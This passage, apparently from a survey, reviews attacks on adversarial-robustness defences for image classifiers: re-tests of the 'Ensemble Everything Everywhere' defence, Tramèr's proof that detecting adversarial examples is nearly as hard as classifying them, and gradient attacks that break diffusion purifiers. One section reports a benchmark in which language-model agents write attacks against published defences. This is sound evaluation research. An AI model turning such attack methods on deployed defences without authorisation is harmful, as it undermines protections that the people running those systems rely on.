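In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attacks could have worked. They plotted the network's error over small steps away from an image, some towards a known adversarial example and some at right angles to that direction. The surface was covered in spikes, which would trap an attack that follows the gradient. When they held the random choices fixed, the surface became much smoother.

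As a second check, they replaced the network's last layer and trained the new one so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples, so its failure to find one cannot show that none exists.

CrossMax was the other obstacle to the attack. It selects a single score for each class, so the gradient carries information about only a few layers, and a small change to the image can alter which ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed their perturbations on a copy of the network that averaged the votes, then tested the images on the real defence. The table shows how accuracy (in per cent) fell as they improved the attack.

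| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With gradients averaged over random choices (EOT) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more averaging and a logit-based loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The second team, working separately, got nearly the same result. Its attack began with three times the permitted perturbation budget and reduced it in stages, which made it easier to find a promising direction early.

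The figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far larger. Zhang and colleagues tested networks they had trained with the released code. They could not test the larger networks behind the 72% claim, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. The larger networks might hold up somewhat better, though the attack does not depend on network size.

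The meaningful-looking perturbations were misleading evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have gradients that make sense to people, but networks that aren't robust can have them too. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences of 2020, had already produced interpretable perturbations despite having little robustness.

Fort found an error in the first version of the re-evaluation. Each stage of the attack measured its perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and checked them against the originals with a separate program.

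### Handing the work to AI agents

Known techniques were enough to break this defence and the thirteen before it, so a language model might be able to apply them. An AI agent that writes a new attack for each defence would also avoid the objection of Tramèr and colleagues, which applies most strongly to a fixed package such as AutoAttack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this, using 51 real implementations of published defences and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course on attacking defences.

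The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy drops below half its clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues' agent works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, then take many. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

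Most failures came before any attack had begun. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks, which is more a programming problem than a security one. But the agent never found the remedy for defences whose obfuscated gradients were non-zero and pointed the wrong way.

In the July 2025 conference version of their study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4, which broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the course versions. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively. These are the newest published results on the benchmark, but the models are now well over a year old, so current ones would probably do better. In the first version of the study, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on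 the model.

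## The proof that detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detecting adversarial examples can be than classifying them. Researchers had largely assumed that detection was the easier task. The theorem states that, given a detector that works against every perturbation up to size ε, one can build a classifier that is equally robust up to size ε/2, with no extra training data. The classifier may be far too slow to run, but researchers can still use the theorem to check a claim about a detector against the much better-tested results for classifiers.

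### What counts as an error

For an ordinary classifier f, the robust error at distance ε is the share of images that an attacker can get mislabelled:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Here x is a clean image, y is its correct label, and x̂ is any altered version of x within distance ε. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

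A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a whole system that either labels an image or rejects it, written ⊥. Its robust error is:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big]$$

The system fails on an image if it accepts some altered version and gives it a wrong label. It also fails if it mislabels or rejects the clean image. Without this second condition, a detector that rejected everything would have a perfect score.

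### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's classifier handles an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

In a simplified example, images are points on a line, a clean picture of a cat is at 0, and ε is 8. The detector labels every point from −3 to 3 "cat", rejects points farther out, up to 8 on either side, and labels everything beyond 8 "dog". No change of up to 8 makes the detector accept a wrong label, so it is robust on this picture.

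If an attacker moves the picture to 4, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range lie between 0 and 3, and all of them are labelled "cat", so the classifier answers correctly. If the attacker could move the picture to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and might find a "dog" just beyond 8. The guarantee therefore stops at 4, half the detector's distance.

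The general proof supposes that the classifier mislabels some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x. This can happen in only three ways:

- The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector is not robust on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted image x′ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from x to x′ is no longer than the detour through x̂:

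$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector therefore accepts a mislabelled image within ε of x, so again it is not robust on x. If instead the search found nothing and the classifier guessed wrong, the detector must reject x, because x is within ε/2 of x̂. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

Whenever the classifier fails on an image, the detector also fails on it, so the classifier's robust error at ε/2 cannot exceed the detector's at ε. The classifier's clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, because the classifier copies every label the detector gives.

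Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid message, which for 001 is 000. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages and perturbations to flipped bits.

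The search makes the classifier slow. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, it covers changes of up to four whole-number steps in each of 3,072 colour values, or roughly 10^2,931 versions of the image. Following gradients might find an accepted image quickly, but the proof requires a search that always finds one if it exists.

Limits that hold for every classifier, fast or slow, carry over to detectors. For example, Tsipras and colleagues had proved that in certain tasks no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy at some distance ε. By Tramèr's theorem, no detector can have both at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

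### The converse and its cost

The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepts an altered image x̂, within ε of the clean image x, under a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. That midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x. The argument requires such a midpoint, which always exists for L2 and L∞ distances.

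Turning a classifier into a detector this way lowers clean accuracy, because the detector rejects any clean image that lies too close to a boundary between classes. Its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues would yield a detector with a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 16/255, but the detector would correctly label only 73.7% of clean images, compared with 93.7% for the original network.

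*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this direction to build a defence that combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled, possibly altered test images before choosing a model. Its theory led to a practical method with 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier the paper cites. Bartoldson and colleagues have since come within a fraction of a point of 73.9% without rejecting images or seeing the batch first.

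### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr begins by imagining two claims about CIFAR-10, one of a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 and the other of a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. In 2021 the best classifier trained without extra images reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would have considered the first claim a breakthrough. They might not have questioned the second, even though it implies the first if computing time is ignored.

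Tramèr then examined 14 published detectors in this way. Few papers report robust error as the theorem defines it, so Tramèr worked out a lower limit on robust accuracy from the figures they do report:

$$1 - R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{clean error})$$

The limit is conservative because it can count the same image more than once. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed at most 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4.0. It rejected up to 20% of normal images, and its classifier mislabelled 5%. These error rates add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% at an L2 distance of 2.0.

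Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. The table shows the five described in earlier sections. Ma and colleagues' detector is the one based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
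| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |

By then, stronger attacks had already defeated all five on at least one dataset, three of them in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests. Most of the 14 papers had tested only static attacks. Adaptive tests could also overstate robustness. Raghuram and colleagues ran one on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often submit a real image of another digit, but their attack did not exploit this, so the detector appeared to be at least 74% robust.

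The audit is slightly unfair to some designers, because it treats results against a few fixed attacks as claims about all attacks. Xu and colleagues, for example, made no such claim. The audit still shows that the published numbers were very unlikely to hold in the worst case.

Certified defences allow a more reliable comparison, since their figures come from proofs and a better attack cannot lower them. A certified classifier from 2020 had robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector from 2021 had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, twice the classifier's distances. The match is close, but it rests on only two pairs of numbers. Tramèr also concedes that the theorem means less for certified defences, because unlimited computing time would make certification easier by letting one check every image within the perturbation budget.

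### How far the argument reaches

A detector's designer can accept the theorem and still defend the result, since a slow but very robust classifier is conceivable. Tramèr answers that nobody knew how to gain robustness from computing time alone. Adversarial training already achieved 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the limiting factor seemed to be data. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only after training, when it can no longer learn.

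This answer is somewhat weaker now. Bartoldson and colleagues did gain robustness from computing power, partly by using it to generate more training images. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that computation after the input arrives can make a defence stronger. But their task is an artificial one in which each input has many valid answers, unlike image classification. They also cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, which found that none of several image defences that do extra work on each input improved on a fixed model. If a detector's results imply a breakthrough, that is therefore still a good reason to distrust them, but it does not refute them.

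A more basic gap is that the theorem counts every adversarial example that exists, including those no attacker could find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where adversarial examples exist but are impractical to find. Each input carries a short digital signature, which the classifier checks before giving a label. An attacker who alters the input needs a new valid signature, and forging one would take an impractical amount of computation. Rejecting inputs with invalid signatures therefore stops every realistic attacker, but the system isn't robust by Tramèr's definition because altered inputs with valid signatures exist. Ordinary photographs have no such signature, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification.

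The theorem also covers only worst-case attacks within a fixed distance, so a detector may still be useful against attackers who do not know about it. The proof does not apply to stickers and other patches when their size is measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, because that measure does not obey the triangle inequality. Even where the theorem applies, detectors keep an advantage, since they can aim to handle perturbations twice as large as an equally robust classifier can.

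### Two recent detectors

Applying the test today requires a newer benchmark than 79%. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has an accuracy of 93.7% on clean images and a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 8/255, so its robust accuracy at 4/255 must be between the two. The 2021 classifier's accuracy fell fairly steadily, from 85% at 2/255 to 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, which suggests that the newer network's accuracy at 4/255 is in the mid-80s.

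*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that an adversarial perturbation often grows abruptly at one or two layers of a network. Its detector uses small added networks, trained only on normal images, to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of the last layer. The detector treats an image as suspicious if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. A second score measures how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed.

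They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false positive rate of 5% and a classifier that was right on 92.5% of clean images. Against static projected gradient descent, the system rejected or correctly labelled 99.3% of altered images, which implies a classifier with at least 87% robust accuracy at 4/255. Against AutoAttack, the figure was 88.9%, which implies at least 76% robust accuracy. Both implied accuracies are close to the benchmark, but the tested classifier has only 1.7 million parameters and was never trained on adversarial examples. Without the detector, both attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%.

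Yun and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that raised the classifier's error and lowered the detector's score at the same time. At the attack's most effective setting, the system withstood it on only 20.7% of the images it had originally labelled correctly. That is 19% of all images, or as little as 14% after subtracting clean images that the detector rejects, so the results no longer implied a robust classifier.

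Yun and colleagues got a much better result, about 93%, by pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier. The implied robust accuracy at 4/255 depends on that classifier's clean accuracy. If the clean accuracy were 80%, the implied robust accuracy would be at least 70%, which is unremarkable. If it were 93%, the implied robust accuracy would be at least 82%, close to the benchmark. They say that stronger attacks aimed at the detector still need testing.

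Vashagh and Razavi-Far's November 2026 detector does not imply a breakthrough in robust classification. It uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on images altered to fool both. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adaptive attack got 57.2% of its adversarial images past the verifier. With a false positive rate of 5.6% and a clean error of 7.0%, the robust accuracy is at least 30%. That figure is believable, but an adversarially trained classifier can achieve much higher robust accuracy at the same budget without rejecting any images.

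Nearly all of the verifier's strength also comes from adversarial training. Without it, the share of adversarial images that got through rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) likewise found that training the classifier to be more robust improved detection, with no change to the detector. Both results fit the idea that detection and robust classification improve together.

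Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked a simple detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of its class. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack evaded this detector every time. Tramèr's audit had included a detector of the same type, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018. Its results implied a robust accuracy of at least 81%, compared with 59% for the best classifier.

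## Cleaning images with diffusion models

Purification repairs an image instead of rejecting it. Two early purification methods, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, performed poorly in the 2018 re-test. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used diffusion models, which produce far more realistic images. Their filter, DiffPure, at first seemed to beat adversarial training, but later attacks reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to about 47%, and to 17% when the attacker had ten tries with each image.

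### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. In training, the network receives natural images with random noise of varying strength and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards in many small steps, often 1,000. At each step, the network predicts the noise n̂ in the current image x_t, and the model subtracts a little of it:

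$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\hat{n}(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here β_t is the strength of the noise for step t, and α_t measures how much of the original picture is left at that step. The last term adds a little fresh noise, so two runs from the same starting point give different pictures.

DiffPure starts from the incoming image, x_a, instead of pure noise. On a scale where time 0 is the image itself and time 1 is pure noise, it jumps forward to a chosen time t*:

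$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;n$$

The noise n has a standard deviation of 1 for every pixel value. DiffPure then runs the model backwards from t* to 0 and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither network needs training on adversarial examples.

### How much noise to add

A t* that is too small leaves the perturbation in place, while one that is too large removes so much of the picture that the model may produce a different one. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used a t* of 0.1. With the usual settings, α(0.1) is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 43 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. At a t* of 0.5, the image keeps 28% of its contrast, and the noise is ten times as strong relative to the picture.

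Raising t*, which sets how much noise DiffPure adds, from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered its clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised its accuracy against one adaptive attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested a wider range of t* values with a stronger attack. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, while accuracy under attack rose until t* reached about 0.2 and then fell.

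Nie and colleagues supported the method with two theorems. The first shows that adding noise to both clean and adversarial images always reduces the difference between their distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But it does not show that the difference is small at a usable t*, and a simple calculation suggests that it may not be. A perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. At a t* of 0.1, the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.17, about a tenth of the perturbation's length, so the perturbation is easy to detect for anyone who knows its direction. The noise would match it only at a t* of about 0.5, where little of the picture remains.

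The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With high probability:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma(t^*)\,C_2$$

Here δ is the perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms show why t* should not be too large. But the limit is lowest when t* is 0 and the filter does nothing, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. For CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.1, the second term alone is more than seven times the length of the perturbation.

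### Why the output should be a natural image

The case for purification by diffusion has five premises:

1. The added noise hides the perturbation, so the noisy image looks like a natural image with noise.
2. Given such an image, the network correctly estimates which natural images could have produced it.
3. The model therefore outputs a natural image close to the input.
4. Natural images that close to the input show the same object as the original.
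5. The classifier labels natural images correctly.

If the network were perfect, the probability of each possible output x̂ would follow a formula that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak* (2025), take from earlier work by Xiao and colleagues:

$$\Pr(\hat{x}\,|\,x_a) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat{x}-x_a\|^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right)$$

The factor p(x̂) is how probable the image x̂ is among natural images, and the exponential favours images close to the input. An image that contains an unnatural pattern has a very low p(x̂), so the model should almost never produce it.

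The calculation above casts doubt on the first premise. The fourth can also fail, because noise removes detail and the detail the model invents to replace it may belong to another class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this "purification error". The fifth premise is true of most natural images but not all, and an attacker can look for the exceptions.

The second premise is the weakest. The denoiser is itself a neural network, trained on natural images with random noise added, and it is not guaranteed to predict well on inputs chosen to mislead it. Defense-GAN had a similar weakness, because its generator could produce adversarial digits.

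### The first results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure reached 70.6% robust accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 that used no extra data. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure reached 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

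DiffPure also did better than adversarial training on types of perturbation that the training had not covered. A network trained on L∞ perturbations kept 19.2% accuracy against L2 perturbations of length 1, and 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the picture. DiffPure kept 70.9% and 55.0%.

These were adaptive tests, which required the gradient of the whole system. The usual way to compute it stores the network's internal activity at every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the steps. This needs little memory, but it is exact only if the steps are infinitely small.

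They also checked for obfuscated gradients with Square Attack, which does not use gradients. It left DiffPure with 85.4% accuracy, so it was weaker than the gradient-based attack, as expected when gradients are good. But the two attacks could both be much weaker than the best possible attack, so passing this check does not show that the gradients are good.

### Better gradients

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with exact gradients from a shorter diffusion run, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and so fits in memory. They used these gradients to attack the full run. Projected gradient descent, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws, reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.8%. The same attack with adjoint gradients reduced it only to 74.4%.

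AutoAttack with the better gradients reduced accuracy only to 63.6%. Lee and Kim therefore recommend testing these filters with ordinary projected gradient descent with averaging, although AutoAttack is the standard for adversarially trained networks.

The attacks were even more successful against GDMP, a purifier that pulls the picture back towards the input at each step to preserve its content. They reduced its accuracy to 24.1%, compared with 75.6% under BPDA. Accuracy was 38.4% without the pull towards the input, so the pull had made the filter weaker, probably because staying close to the input also preserves the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's poor results to treating the filter as the identity function, which works for blurring and JPEG but not for diffusion purifiers, because they change even clean images too much.

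In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) solved the memory problem differently, by saving only the picture at each step and recomputing the network's internal activity one step at a time while working backwards. They also gave the attack a second goal of pushing each partly denoised picture away from the picture at the same noise level when noise was being added. This gives the attacker a useful gradient midway through the process, not only at the end. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 40.9% to 28.1% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. *ADBM* (2024), which used full gradients and many random draws, obtained a similar 45.8% for DiffPure.

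Lee and Kim also tested their own purifier, which cleans each image eight times, adding little noise at first and more later, and combines ten runs. Its accuracy under attack was 55.8% on CIFAR-10, nine points higher than DiffPure's but about ten points lower than that of the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. On ImageNet it reached 42.2%, more than the adversarially trained ResNet-50s they tested. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested this purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not one designed for it.

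Using attacks with better gradients, Lee and Kim found that adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained classifier reduced its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Nie and colleagues had previously reported that the two defenses together were more robust than either alone.

### Ten tries with the same image

All these tests purified each finished adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier then labelled it correctly. Averaged over many images, the results give a fair estimate of how often a single submission will be classified correctly. But they do not show how many images an attacker could get misclassified by resubmitting them, which is the weakness of random defences that Lucas and colleagues describe.

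Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) purified each image several times in *DiffHammer* and counted the attack as successful if the classifier mislabeled any of the purified versions. They argued that averaging gradients over all the random draws wastes effort, because some draws are much easier to attack than others and the gradients may conflict. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable draws. With ten purifications per image, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.7%.

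Allowing the attacker ten tries is a reasonable way to model a login system that locks users out after repeated failures. An attacker targeting a spam filter may have no such limit. The single-purification figure is more relevant if a wrong label does harm only once and the attacker cannot resubmit the image.

### DiffBreak's corrections

Kassis and colleagues found faults in every earlier program that computed gradients by recomputing the denoising steps:

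- **Too few random draws.** Earlier programs processed the draws one after another, which was slow, so researchers used few of them and got noisy gradients. Processing them in parallel made up to 128 draws practical on CIFAR-10.
- **Mismatched times.** Rounding in a standard software library meant that the denoising network could run at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes.
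- **Different random numbers.** Some purifiers use their random numbers in ways that affect the gradient. If the backward pass draws new ones, the gradient belongs to a different run.
- **Missing paths.** In purifiers such as GDMP, the input also influences the picture through the guidance. Earlier programs ignored this influence when they computed the gradient.
- **A faulty shortcut.** The DiffHammer program used a version of Lee and Kim's shorter run, but implemented it incorrectly.

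The fourth fault had the largest effect. MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so a gradient calculation that ignores the guidance misses every path from the input to the label. Its designers had reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy fell to 2.7% when an image counted as a failure if any of 128 purifications led to a wrong label.

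Correcting the gradients made less difference to attacks on DiffPure with one purification per image than with ten. With one purification, Kassis and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 48.1% using only ten attack steps, while Lee and Kim had reduced it to 47% in 2023 using 200. With ten purifications, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 17.2%, and when Kassis and colleagues reran the DiffHammer attack with corrected gradients, accuracy was 10.2% instead of 22.7%.

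The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The first four rows use a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and the others use the larger WideResNet-70-16.

| Test | Purifications per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, static AutoAttack | 1 | 89.6% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 1 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, projected gradient descent | 1 | 46.8% |
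| Kang and colleagues, DiffAttack | 1 | 46.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, DiffHammer | 10, all must be right | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | 10, all must be right | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | 10, majority vote | 39.5% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that the techniques DiffAttack and DiffHammer add are unnecessary once the gradients are computed correctly. The evidence is mixed. On ImageNet, DiffAttack did worse than plain AutoAttack against one classifier. On CIFAR-10, DiffHammer lowered accuracy to 10.2%, compared with 17.2% for AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this size to chance, but this one amounts to 18 of their 256 test images.

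### Steering the diffusion model

The main theoretical claim in *DiffBreak* is that an attack with correct gradients mainly targets the diffusion model, not the classifier. This differs from the usual view, in which the diffusion model is a fixed filter that keeps producing natural images and the attacker hopes some of them will fool the classifier. Kassis and colleagues rewrite the attacker's goal as an average over every path the denoising process might take. The gradient of this average passes through the denoising network at every step, so an attacker who follows it changes which images the model tends to produce, until many of them belong to the wrong class.

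This directly challenges the second premise, that the network estimates natural images correctly. The proof describes the attack as optimising the network's parameters, which is misleading because the attacker changes only the input, searching for one on which the network's errors favour the wrong class. The proof shows that an attack can work this way, but not how often it succeeds. That depends on how large the network's errors are within the perturbation budget, which only experiments can measure.

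### Majority voting and smooth perturbations

If one purification is unreliable, a defender can make several purified copies, classify each one and take the most common label. If each copy of an adversarial image gets the correct label 70% of the time, at least six of ten copies will be right about 85% of the time. If the attacker has reduced the rate to 40%, at least six will be right only about 17% of the time. Voting therefore helps when an attack has only partly succeeded, but makes other failures more consistent.

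With a majority vote over ten purified copies of each image, DiffPure kept 39.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on clean images rose slightly to 91.0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight copies and a WideResNet-50-2 classifier, it kept 29.7% under attack, compared with 12.1% when all eight labels had to be right. To defeat the vote, an attacker needs one perturbation that works for most random draws. Kassis and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to the difficulty of finding such a perturbation, because the added noise masks large changes to individual pixels.

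They then designed an attack that avoids such changes. It passes the image through a series of adjustable filters rather than altering pixels independently. Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Every pixel has its own weights, which the attacker adjusts by following the gradient. The resulting perturbation is low-frequency, meaning that it varies smoothly across the picture. A diffusion model tends to remove fine speckle because natural images contain little of it, but it is less likely to remove smooth changes in shade because these are common in natural images.

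This attack almost completely defeated majority voting. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 copies per image, and to 0% on ImageNet with all three classifiers tested. An adversarially trained classifier did not help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was still only 0.8%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 39.5%, because the low-frequency attack has no L∞ limit. Instead, it must stay within 0.05 on LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed by a neural network. Kassis and colleagues cite earlier work to support the claim that changes within this limit are imperceptible, and did not test this with human viewers themselves. The result shows that voting fails against an attacker who only needs the image to look unchanged, which is closer to a real attacker's situation. It does not show how much further an L∞ attack could reduce the 39.5%.

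### Randomness as the source of robustness

DiffPure still resists some attacks, and several studies have examined why. Nie and colleagues found early evidence suggesting that randomness in the denoising steps contributes. When they removed it and kept only the noise added at the start, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this further by giving the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use. It concludes that these purifiers mainly rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and can do little to remove perturbations. Lucas and colleagues' experiment with fixed random numbers partly supports this conclusion. Their diffusion purifier lost accuracy but kept 67%, so randomness was not its only protection against that attack.

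*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that purified images end up farther from the clean image than the attacked images were. One would expect this from a model that adds strong noise and then generates new detail, but it contradicts the idea that purification restores the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purification usually weakens or redirects perturbations and seldom removes them completely.

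Robustness that comes from randomness can still be useful. If the defender draws new random numbers for each image, the attacker cannot know them in advance, and majority voting prevents an attacker from succeeding with one lucky draw. However, the attacker can also average over many draws, and the low-frequency attack shows that some perturbations work for nearly all of them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations so that it learns to remove them, and reports that this improves robustness. But this method loses one of purification's original advantages, that it needed no adversarial training.

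### Realistic compression without randomness

Researchers can use learned image compression to separate the effect of randomness from that of realistic output. The compression models that Räber and colleagues tested also replace an image with a plausible reconstruction, but they always produce the same output for the same input. The MRIC model, like CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, and HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior.

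The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step adaptive attacks. For each model except MRIC, Räber and colleagues used the most effective of several attacks. These included exact gradients, BPDA with a network trained to imitate the filter, and an attack designed only to distort the reconstruction. They tested MRIC with exact gradients alone.

| Filter | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
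|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

The realistic version was harder to attack in every comparison. Randomness cannot explain the difference, and Räber and colleagues argue that obfuscated gradients do not explain it either. But the attacks ran for only ten steps, and extending the attack to 400 steps had nearly halved CRDR's accuracy. Realistic texture makes adversarial perturbations harder to find, but these results do not show how much robustness would remain after a thorough attack. Räber and colleagues did not run the same comparison on diffusion models because it would have required too much computation.

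### Newer purifiers and the cost per image

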